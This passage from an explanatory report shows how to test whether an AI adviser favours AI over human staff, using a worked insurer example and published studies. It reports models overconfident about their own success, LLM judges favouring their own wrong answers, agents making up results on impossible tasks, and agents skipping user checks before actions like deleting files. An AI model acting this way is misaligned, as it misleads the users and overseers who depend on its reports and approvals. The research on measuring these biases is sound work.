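Even if AI programs are growing quickly, that growth cannot explain why the models overestimated them, because the actual number of awards already includes it. The researchers' reply therefore works here. A model that repeated last year's figure would underestimate a growing program. Computing degrees at all levels also rose, from 81,767 in 2013–14 to 162,658 in 2021–22, according to the Department of Labor's proposal. If the models expected AI programs to grow faster than they did, that mistake counts as pro-AI bias.

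A more plausible explanation that doesn't involve bias is that many AI programs are new. A four-year degree that opened in 2022 would normally have no graduates before 2026, however popular it was. A model that didn't account for this delay would overestimate the number of graduates from any new program, whether or not it taught AI. Among the programs eligible for the study, 72.70% of AI records had a counterpart from the previous year, compared with 93.09% of non-AI records.

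Trabelsi and colleagues anticipated this problem and matched programs on whether they had such a record. When they repeated the analysis using only programs that did, the relative overestimation fell from 28.47% to 14.57%. They accept that the programs' age contributes to the overall figure. If each part of the sample counts in proportion to its size, the relative overestimation for the 146 program-years without a previous record would have to be roughly 85% to produce the overall 28.47%.

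Matching may not make those 146 cases fully comparable, because a missing record can mean different things. An AI program may have no record because it has just opened, while an older computing program may have none because it skipped a year or changed its classification. The new program is much less likely to have students ready to graduate. Matching on the year each program opened would deal with this. Until someone does that, 14.57% is the safer figure, and its interval only just excludes zero.

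## Checking predictions about what AI can do

Salary and degree estimates concern the market for AI skills, so they are weak evidence of how capable an adviser expects AI to be. A more direct test is to ask the adviser how likely AI and a human each are to succeed at a task, and then have both attempt it.

Testing an adviser's probabilities takes a large set of predictions, because a single prediction of 80% is consistent with either outcome. An adviser is *calibrated* if the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success succeed 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The simplest summary of calibration is the average gap, which is the mean stated probability minus the share of tasks that succeeded. A positive gap means the adviser is overconfident.

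Suppose the insurer with 200 types of claim has AI and staff separately settle the same 400 claims, and auditors check both sets of results. The figures are invented.

| | Average stated probability of a correct settlement | Settled correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 88% | 70% | +18 points |
| Staff | 80% | 74% | +6 points |
| AI minus staff | +8 points | −4 points | +12 points |

The adviser is overconfident about both AI and staff, but by 12 points more about AI, so it ranks AI first when staff did better. As with signed errors, only the 12-point difference counts toward pro-AI bias. If AI was right and staff wrong, or the reverse, on 120 of the claims, the margin of error on that difference is about five points either way.

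The predictions could have a gap of zero and still not be useful. An adviser that gave AI a 70% chance on every claim would be perfectly calibrated here, but it couldn't help the insurer decide which claims to give to AI. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

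The difference between the gaps can also mislead. Estimates often sit too close to some middle value *m*, so that the stated probability is *m* + *k*(actual rate − *m*), with *k* between 0 and 1. If AI really succeeds at rate *a* and humans at rate *h*, the gap for AI exceeds the gap for humans by

(1 − *k*)(*h* − *a*).

With *k* at 0.5, *a* at 30% and *h* at 70%, the adviser appears to favour AI by 20 points, although it treats both the same way. With the two success rates reversed, it would appear to favour humans by 20. The reviewer should therefore include some tasks that AI does better and some that humans do better. A real bias toward AI would show up in both sets, whereas this kind of error always favours whichever side does worse.

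People similarly overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. They misjudge other people's performance in the same direction, but by more. Moore and Healy described this pattern in 2008, and *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) applies their work to language models.

### How well models predict AI's success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding changes to real software. A model first read the code, without being able to run or change it, and estimated the probability that an agent built on the same model would succeed. The agent then attempted the task, which provided the outcome. Other copies of the model judged the finished work. Some were simply asked to review it, and others were told to look for bugs.

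| Model | Actual success | Average estimate beforehand | Gap beforehand | Gap after ordinary review | Gap after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | +35 | +39 | +26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | +77 | +55 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | +37 | +34 | +20 |

The estimates made beforehand had discrimination scores between 0.53 and 0.64, so they were also of little use for predicting which tasks would fail. Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad work about equally, so it became more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

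These errors are large, but the tasks were hard for AI at the time, and overconfidence is most likely on hard tasks. The models are also about a year old. If a newer model succeeded on 70% of the tasks and still predicted 70%, the gap would disappear even if the model were no better at identifying which tasks it could do.

A model might be overconfident because it favours its own work, so Kaddour and colleagues had two models judge each other's code, using 25 cases per comparison. GPT-5.2-Codex's average confidence was 74% for its own code and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini was more confident in GPT's code (91%) than in its own (72%). Both models were overconfident about their own code and each other's, so a preference for their own work can't explain the general pattern. The test can't rule out a preference for AI work over human work, because no human wrote any of the code.

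Models are also overconfident on easier work, such as the 1,140 short programming tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. Among Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. On question answering, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* that five models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. People who were about as accurate as the better models were far less overconfident about their own answers.

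Models can do well at other kinds of prediction. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus in which a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question, a margin well within the range of chance. The comparison is loose because forecasting bots and coding models are different systems, but it suggests that overconfidence about AI's success is not just a general inability to estimate probabilities.

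### Whether failure corrects the error

An adviser that learned from its mistakes would need less correction from the reviewer. One experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* tested whether models do learn from their mistakes by offering them nine programming contracts in a row. A model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them, and they let it see its earlier results.

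GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, mainly because it took fewer risks. It became only somewhat less overconfident and no better at recognising which tasks it could do. After eight contracts, every model still expected to succeed more than half the time. The models' choices were reasonable given those expectations, so better estimates would have led to better decisions.

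Estimates of success made while the work is in progress are no more dependable. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. It fell by similar amounts on attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through another set of software tasks.

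Training on outcomes has worked better than showing a model its failures. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each step the agent stated its confidence *c* that it would eventually succeed, and part of its reward was

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The highest expected reward comes from stating the true probability. If the real chance is 30%, for example, a stated 30% earns 0.79 on average and a stated 90% earns only 0.43. After training, the typical distance between stated confidence and actual success fell from 42 points to less than 12. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and it remained much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An adviser trained this way would still need a fresh check on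 unfamiliar work.

### How well models predict human success

Models overrate humans too. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had more than 20 models rate how difficult exam questions would be for students, then compared the ratings with real test results, which for each medical question came from more than 300 students. The stronger models rated too many questions as easy, so they overestimated the students. The models also ranked the questions poorly, with an average correlation of 0.28 between estimated and actual difficulty. GPT-5, at 0.34, did worse than the older GPT-4.1, at 0.44.

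Models err in the same direction on other exams. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of reading and writing questions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study by Brant and colleagues in which ten models tended to underestimate difficulty on a 1,031-question national test in Brazil. One likely reason is that models rate questions as easy for everyone when they can answer them easily. If so, a stronger adviser could overrate people by more, which would make its overconfidence about AI look less one-sided.

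None of these studies includes the full test, which requires a probability of success for AI and one for humans on the same tasks. Li and colleagues come closest, because their models also answered the questions themselves and predicted their own errors, though barely better than chance. But a difficulty rating is not a probability of success, so the models' error about humans can't be subtracted from their error about themselves. The overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured may therefore be bias toward AI, optimism about everyone, or both.

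Models appear to rate AI above people in some settings. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), 21 of 28 models expected AI opponents to play a strategic game more rationally than human ones. This expectation may be correct, but checking it requires a record of how AI and human opponents actually play.

### When the adviser's knowledge is out of date

Outdated knowledge can make an adviser greatly underrate AI. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. An adviser whose knowledge ended in December 2025 could have remembered the 40% correctly and still been 54 points too low nine months later.

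Asking an AI adviser how current its knowledge is may not help. According to *LLMLagBench*, DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1, released in August 2025, gave its knowledge cutoff as October 2023, while the benchmark estimated July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, while its developer gave January 2025.

The training cutoff dates that developers state aren't exact either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that they may cover only the main stage of training, and that a model can know about events from a few months later. If a reviewer tests an AI adviser on a result that came out shortly after the stated date, the adviser may be remembering it rather than predicting it.

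There is little direct evidence that outdated knowledge makes models underrate current AI. The studies of success found overestimates instead, even though a model's training text mostly predates the model. To test for this directly, a researcher could ask the adviser to estimate how named systems released after its cutoff perform on certain tasks, then give it recent results for other tasks and ask again. If the estimates were too low at first and then rose to about the right level, outdated knowledge would be the likely cause.

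There is better evidence that models underrate AI's speed. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how long they would take on 68 short tasks. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times, although two small open-weight models tended to guess too low. Garikaparthi argues that models learn from text how long tasks take people but have no information about their own speed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that newer agents also overestimated their times, by an average factor of about 3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.4 for GPT-6 Astra and 1.3 for Fable 5.1. The two studies used different tasks, so these figures don't show that models have improved.

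This error comes from missing rather than outdated knowledge, but it shows that the same adviser could overstate AI's chances of success and understate its speed. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked models how long a skilled professional would take. Fable 5's estimate was about four times its estimate for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was about three times. Without timing professionals on the same tasks, nobody can tell whether those ratios favour AI or humans.

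### Forecasts that seemed too favourable to AI

Predictions about future AI are harder to judge when they are made, because the outcome doesn't exist yet. Expert expectations are an imperfect standard for judging them. Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to a forecasting panel, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most groups had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they expected within six months generally took between six and 18 months.

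| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
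| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as one with a Millennium Prize | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Disagreement with expert opinion is weak evidence of bias, because expert opinion is only what people believed at the time. Suppose an adviser had predicted in August 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would reach 90% by the end of 2026. That prediction would have seemed to oversell AI, since it was 58 points above Todd's forecast, but it would have been at least four points too low. Similarly, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

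Todd's results don't justify raising every forecast about AI. Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several of them depend on the same underlying trend, so the misses aren't independent. And most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Some forecasts also overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of the scenario's authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Whether a forecast is too high or too low depends on the question as well as the forecaster,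 so a reviewer has to score an adviser on the kind of prediction it will make.

### From a test score to a workplace

An adviser can correctly predict an AI's test score and still be wrong about what AI will do for an employer. One reason is that the tested task may be only one step in a longer process. Suppose an insurer's staff take 10 minutes to decide a claim and a supervisor takes 15 to approve it. AI that decides in one minute cuts the total from 25 minutes to 16. But if the supervisor was already busy all day, the insurer still settles no more claims per day. Something like this may be happening in software. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises press coverage of a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because the people reviewing it couldn't keep up.

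Real work also includes tasks that nobody can complete, such as processing an insurance claim that lacks a vital document, while many tests contain only solvable ones. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered computer tasks to make them impossible, for example by asking for eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but it also stopped, gave the right reason and avoided making up a result in only 26.

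The researchers then adjusted the *harness*, the prompts and software that control how a model works, without changing the model. The score on the 64 tasks rose from 45% to 94%. A similar adjustment for customer-service tasks raised the score from 42% to 61% on the tasks used for tuning. On new tasks, the score stayed at 25% for impossible tasks and fell from 59% to 28% for solvable ones. Each new task had only one attempt, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement on the tuning tasks clearly did not carry over to new ones.

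The insurer should therefore test AI on a sample of its own claims, including incomplete ones, and measure the process from arrival to settlement. It shouldn't rely on users' impressions, since programmers have misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

The record of each prediction should include the date the adviser made it, the date by which it should come true, and the exact system it concerns, including the model version, the harness and any tools. It should include the same system details for the adviser, and whether the adviser could search the web, because a search may replace outdated figures with current ones.

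The insurer should repeat the test whenever the adviser or the AI system changes. In the table at the start of this section, the adviser overestimated AI's success rate by 18 points, so the insurer might subtract 18 points from the adviser's future estimates. If an update then raised AI's actual success rate from 70% to 85% and the adviser still predicted 88%, the corrected estimate would be 70%, which is 15 points too low.

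## Comparing choices with the option that proved better

An adviser that exaggerates AI's accuracy may still recommend the right option, and many advisers recommend an option without giving figures. In both cases, the reviewer can compare the adviser's choices with the options that proved better.

Suppose that in the insurer's year-long trial, AI makes fewer errors for 120 of the 200 types of claim, and staff do as well or better for the other 80. These results are invented, like the adviser's 160 recommendations of AI.

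| | Adviser picked AI | Adviser picked staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Staff as good or better | 46 | 34 | 80 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The adviser's lean is 80% and the results justify 60%, so the excess is 20 points. The 46 types for which it picked AI although AI was no better are *unearned credit*, and they make up 23% of the total. In the other direction, it passed over a better AI option for 6 types, or 3%. The excess is the difference between the two:

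excess lean = unearned credit − better AI options passed over = 23 − 3 = 20 points.

This holds for any set of choices. The 160 recommendations of AI and the 120 types where AI is better both include the 114 types where the adviser correctly recommended AI. Subtracting 120 from 160 cancels those 114 and leaves 46 minus 6.

The reviewer should report both numbers, because they can cancel out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) found this in *Act or Escalate?*, where they inferred models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often the models passed cases to a human. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But they were as much as 38 points too low on loan applications and as much as 27 points too high on spotting toxic comments.

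As with even-handed error, the excess depends on how often AI is better. The insurer's adviser wrongly picked AI for 57.5% of the types where staff were as good or better, and wrongly picked staff for 5% of the types where AI was better. If AI improved until it was better for 190 of the 200 types, and those rates stayed the same, the adviser would make about 6 mistakes in AI's favour and about 10 against it. It would then seem to undersell AI slightly, although its error rates hadn't changed. The two rates therefore describe the adviser better than the excess does, since the excess describes its effect on one set of decisions.

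Some wrong choices also add more errors than others. If staff err on 6% of a type of claim, sending that type to AI adds one error per 1,000 claims when AI errs on 6.1%, and 40 when AI errs on 10%. The trial is also most likely to be wrong about which side is better when their error rates are close. If it were wrong for one type in ten, and equally likely to be wrong whichever side was better, AI would really be better for 62.5% of types, and the excess would be 17.5 points.

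### Why the lean can rank advisers wrongly

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, gave a model and a person one piece each in a shared maze, which they completed when either piece reached the target. On every turn the model could move its own piece or give the move to its partner. The researchers set up 40 games in which the model's piece was two steps closer, 40 in which the partner's was, and 40 in which the distances were equal. These are the first moves of two of the four models:

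| | Moved its own piece, all 120 games | Moved its own piece when the partner was closer | Gave the move away when its own piece was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87 | 7 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Command R | 69 | 23 of 40 | 12 of 40 |

GPT 5.6 Sol made 7 wrong choices and Command R made 35, even though GPT 5.6 Sol chose itself more often. It did so because it always moved its own piece in the games with equal distances, where neither choice was wrong. A reviewer who looked only at how often each model chose itself would miss this and consider GPT 5.6 Sol the more biased of the two.

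The prompt called the partner a "teammate" without identifying it as human, so the experiment measures a preference for oneself rather than for AI. It also measures the quality of choices by distance alone. Command R completed only 22% of mazes when playing alone, so giving the move to a person could have been sensible even when its own piece was closer.

### When the less accurate option is the right choice

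Whether a choice was wrong depends on what the person or model making it was aiming for. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people and 21 models to act as managers and assign projects to an employee or an AI system. The description of each project included the difference in accuracy between the employee and the AI, and how much the employee would enjoy the project compared with their usual work. People typically required about 35 extra points of enjoyment, on a scale from −100 to 100, to give the employee a project that AI would do 10 points more accurately.

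Most models made similar trades, but the stakes affected their choices more than they affected people's. For unimportant projects, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did. For important ones, 19 gave accuracy more weight than people did, and five never gave up any accuracy for the employee's sake. If an adviser assigns work to staff because they enjoy it, it would be a mistake to count that as passing over a better AI option, unless the insurer had said that only errors matter.

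The better choice also depends on costs. In the experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, a model predicted a human decision, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then either acted on its prediction or passed the case to a human. If an error costs *R* times as much as the human's time, the model should act when its probability of being right is at least 1 − 1/*R*, which is 75% when *R* is 4.

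The researchers gave eight models accuracy figures but no costs, and estimated the accuracy at which each began to act more often than not. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, which would be right if an error cost about twice as much as the human's time. For GPT-5-nano it was 91%, which would be right if an error cost about 11 times as much. For two other models the estimate was above 100%, which no costs could justify. So some models rely on humans too much and can pass over a better AI option. Judged at *R* = 4, GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice 64.7% of the time. That rose to 87.1% when the researchers told it the cost ratio and let it reason for longer.

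### Betting on a human or an algorithm

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) ran the most direct experiment on choices between humans and machines, reported in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In mid-2024 they tested eight models from the GPT, Llama and Claude families on six prediction tasks. In the heart disease task, for example, the prompt listed ten patients, each with a cardiologist's prediction, an algorithm's prediction and the actual outcome. One of the two predictors was right nine times and the other five times. The model then had to bet an imaginary $100 on one of them for the next patient.

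The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the 200 trials for each model and task, so a model that always chose correctly would have picked the algorithm 50% of the time. The models chose the algorithm in 69.9% of trials on student performance, 69.6% on reoffending and 52.8% on heart disease. The figures for air traffic, romantic partners and films fell in between. In the heart disease trials, the models chose the cardiologist only 34.6% of the time and declined to choose in the remaining 12.6%, so the algorithm received about 60% of the bets they placed.

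Bo and colleagues also compared how often each model picked the better predictor when that was the algorithm and when it was the human. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the model picked correctly significantly more often when the algorithm was better. Ten showed no significant difference, and three showed the reverse. The models therefore tended to favor the algorithm, but a model in one of those 35 combinations could still have bet on the better human most of the time.

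The paper's regressions show the size of the tilt more clearly. The table converts their coefficients into probabilities for a typical task. Each side was better half the time, so the excess is half the difference between the two success rates.

| Models | Right bet when the algorithm was better | Right bet when the human was better | Excess lean toward the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 78% | 31% | 23 points |
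| Larger, 2024 | 97% | 68% | 14 points |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 98% | 93% | 2 points |
| Larger, January 2026 | 100% | 96% | 2 points |

The smaller 2024 models usually bet on the worse predictor when the better one was human. To test whether the prompt's layout caused this, the researchers repeated two tasks with both predictors described as algorithms. They named the algorithms "A" and "B" in one task and used random strings as names in the other. The models chose A 50% of the time. With the random names, they chose one algorithm 52% of the time, excluding GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose preference the researchers attribute to chance. The lean therefore appeared only when one predictor was human, but this doesn't show how much of it was preference and how much was weak judgement.

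In the January 2026 results, six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were much better at identifying the stronger predictor, and their remaining bias toward the algorithm narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to current advisers. But the newer result doesn't rule out a bias, because the test was too easy for these models. A model that can tell that nine correct predictions are better than five has little room to show a preference, and one might reappear when the two records are closer.

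### Could a prior belief justify the bets?

Ten predictions are a small sample. A model with good earlier reason to trust algorithms could fairly treat five mistakes as bad luck, so betting on the weaker algorithm isn't automatically irrational. Whether the bet is rational depends on how strong that earlier reason would have to be to justify it.

Suppose the model begins with no opinion about the human and treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After nine correct predictions in ten, the human's expected accuracy is

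(9 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 83.3%.

The model's earlier belief in the algorithm can be expressed as *n* previous observations, of which a share *a* were correct. Five correct predictions in ten then bring the algorithm's expected accuracy to

(*an* + 5)/(*n* + 10).

This is higher than the human's 83.3% only if *n* is greater than 3.33/(*a* − 0.833).

| Earlier accuracy of the algorithm | Observations needed to justify the bet |
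|---|---|
| 100% | 21 |
| 95% | 29 |
| 90% | 51 |
| 85% | 201 |
| 83% or less | No number is enough |

The model would need a prior belief as strong as one based on about 29 earlier observations at 95% accuracy. Such a belief might be reasonable for an algorithm that reads postcodes, but it is hard to defend for one that predicts romantic matches or reoffending when the ten predictions are the only evidence about the algorithm in the prompt. An algorithm that was 95% accurate would get five or fewer right out of ten only about once in 16,000 attempts, so the record is a strong reason to doubt the belief.

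The calculation also favors the algorithm because it leaves out the human's expertise. If the model included a prior for the human equivalent to ten observations at 80% accuracy, the algorithm would need 36 observations at 95% instead of 29. A reasonable prior is therefore unlikely to justify most of these bets.

A prior belief that the algorithm is accurate could justify choosing it over a human with a better record if the two records were closer. If the human had made eight correct predictions and the algorithm seven, a belief equivalent to only four earlier observations at 90% accuracy would be enough. A reviewer who wants a harder test than nine against five should therefore lengthen the records as well as narrow the gap. If the human was right 80 times in 100 and the algorithm 70, the belief would have to be equivalent to 89 earlier observations at 90% accuracy.

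### Trust ratings that favoured humans

Bo and colleagues also asked the 2024 models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. The prompts gave no information about performance. All eight models rated the humans higher on average, by 5.14 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) to 30.68 points (Llama 3 70B), and five favoured the human on every task. Most of these models therefore expressed more trust in humans but then bet disproportionately on algorithms. This further weakens the defence based on prior beliefs, since the ratings suggest that any prior belief favoured the human.

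*Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses two terms from economics to describe this kind of mismatch. A *stated preference* is the one a model expresses in answer to a general question, and a *revealed preference* is the one its decisions in specific situations imply. The two preferences were opposite for six of the eight models. The exceptions were Claude 3 Sonnet, which favoured algorithms in both tests on the six shared tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B, which favoured humans in both.

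The comparison is imperfect because only the bets came with a track record. The ratings also compared a named expert, such as a cardiologist, with a plain "algorithm". The gap shrank when the researchers changed "algorithm" to "expert algorithm" and grew when they changed it to "LLM agent", but the human still rated higher in both versions.

In the January 2026 rerun, the average gap in trust was close to zero for five of the six models, and GPT-5 slightly favoured algorithms. Yet all six rated the algorithm higher in significantly more than half of their comparisons. This can happen when the algorithm's leads are more frequent but smaller than the human's. For example, a 5-point lead for the algorithm on 18 tasks and a 10-point lead for the human on 9 average out to zero. The mismatch between ratings and bets had reversed, with the ratings now more favourable to algorithms. A reviewer therefore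 can't assume that stated trust in humans conceals a preference for AI, or the other way round.

The prompt's description of the human also matters. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them how others had supposedly answered. On reading questions, the models followed nine human experts to a wrong answer 36.5% of the time. They followed nine other language models only 16.0% of the time, and nine friends about as often. In another test, the prompt gave conflicting answers from one human and one language model. When the models changed their answers to reading questions, they moved toward the human in 91% of cases if the human was described as an expert, but in only 40% if described as a friend. The prompts contained no track records, so these results don't contradict the bets, but they suggest that the same adviser could give different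 recommendations depending on whether the prompt says "our present staff" or "our senior claims experts".

### How far stated attitudes predict choices

Other research finds that general statements are a weak guide to behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' descriptions of their own habits with human ratings of their answers. The average correlation was only 0.09, although models described their wordiness somewhat better (0.40). *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's behaviour matched other models' answers about themselves (0.35) better than its own answers about itself (0.24).

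More specific questions can predict a model's choices better. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their motivation for individual tasks. Then, in a separate session, they chose between two tasks and did the one they chose. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average.

A specific question can still give the wrong overall rate. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models check with a user before taking actions such as deleting a file. All ten models asked the user less often when they did the work than when they judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate was 47.5% when judging and 4.2% when doing the work. The judgements still helped to predict individual actions, because models were more likely to take an action they had judged acceptable. The two settings differed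 in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear. For the insurer, this suggests that an adviser's stated views may help to identify the types of claim for which it favours AI, but can't show how often it would choose AI.

People show a similar gap. Participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but donations did not differ between participants with an AI adviser, a human adviser, or no adviser.

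### What to include in a test of choices

The insurer should ask for the adviser's opinion of AI and staff, but judge the adviser mainly on its specific choices. If the adviser will assign claims itself, the test should have it assign claims, since its answers about hypothetical assignments may differ from what it does. The prompt should state the aim and the cost of an error, and describe AI and staff in equally flattering or equally plain terms.

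The test also needs enough cases in which staff are better. If AI were better in every case, unearned credit would be impossible, and an adviser that always chose AI would get a perfect score. On the insurer's 200 types, that adviser would be wrong on 80. Having more of these cases also makes the estimate of unearned credit more precise. With 80 cases, the margin of error on the measured rate of 57.5% is about 11 points either way, and with only ten it would be about 31.

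Finding these cases will become harder as AI improves. The insurer could look for them among unusual claims, such as those with missing documents, or create them by showing the adviser invented records in which staff did better. Invented records can show whether the adviser follows the evidence it is given, but not how well it chooses when it has to rely on what it already knows about AI. The insurer should therefore keep as many real cases as it can find.

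## Separating a preference for AI from poor judgement

The insurer's adviser picked AI for 46 of the 80 types of claim where staff were as good or better. These wrong picks alone don't show a preference for AI, because an adviser that can't tell which option is better will sometimes pick the worse one, whether that is AI or staff.

The adviser passed over a better AI option for only 6 of 120 types, so even-handed guessing on all 200 types can't explain the results. But AI's advantage may have been obvious on those 120 types and the staff's advantage slight on the other 80. An adviser that noticed obvious differences and otherwise guessed would then pick AI for about 40 of the 80, and chance could easily raise that to 46. The adviser might also favour any replacement for the present staff, whether or not it was AI.

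An *evaluator-quality control* tests for these possibilities. It measures how often the adviser picks an equally inferior option that it is not suspected of favouring. Researchers developed this control for the related problem that models acting as judges often favour their own answers. In their studies, the rival answer usually comes from another model, so both options are AI. A model could favour its own answers without favouring AI over people, or the other way round. The studies therefore show how to run the test, but not how far advisers favour AI.

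### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), an early study, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. All three tended to favour their own summaries over those by people and other models. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries strengthened this preference. For any two of the models, the probabilities that each gave to its own summary being better added up to more than 100%, so at least one overrated its own summaries. The study couldn't identify which model did so because it had no record of which summary was better.

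*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) solved that problem by using maths, factual and programming questions whose answers a computer can check. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. They saw each pair in both orders, without names. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

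They call it *legitimate self-preference* when a judge picks its own answer and that answer is better, and *harmful self-preference* when it picks its own answer although the other is better. They measure the first as a share of the times the judge picked its own answer, and the second as a share of the times its own answer was worse. If the insurer's adviser were judging its own answers, it would score 71% on the first measure (114 of its 160 picks of AI) and 57.5% on the second (46 of the 80 cases where AI was worse).

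A judge can have high rates of both legitimate and harmful self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own maths answers was legitimate 97% of the time, mainly because its answers were usually right. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. Stronger models generally judged more accurately and had a larger share of legitimate self-preference, but on maths and factual questions they also had higher rates of harmful self-preference.

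The 86% figure is less reliable than it looks. It is an unweighted average over the seven rival models, with 100% for five of them and about 50% for the other two, GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. A strong model rarely loses to a weak one, so some of those 100% figures probably rest on very few questions.

The harmful rate also can't separate a preference from poor judgement. Strong models fail mostly on hard questions, where the right answer is difficult to recognise. A model that made a mistake when answering may also repeat it when judging. If it wrongly calculated that the answer was 12, it may accept 12 from anyone.

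### An equally wrong answer from another model

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than another model's reference answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and had the judge compare again, so that it no longer had its own answer to favour.

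For question *x*, let *s*(*x*, own) be the probability that the judge votes for its own inferior answer over the reference, and *s*(*x*, other) the probability that it votes for the third model's. The self-preference on that question is

Δ(*x*) = *s*(*x*, own) − *s*(*x*, other).

If several other models had also given inferior answers, the researchers averaged over them. They then averaged Δ over all the questions and tested whether the result was above zero. If a judge gave its own wrong answer a 60% chance and other models' wrong answers 55%, only 5 points would be self-preference, although the 60% alone would suggest a heavy bias.

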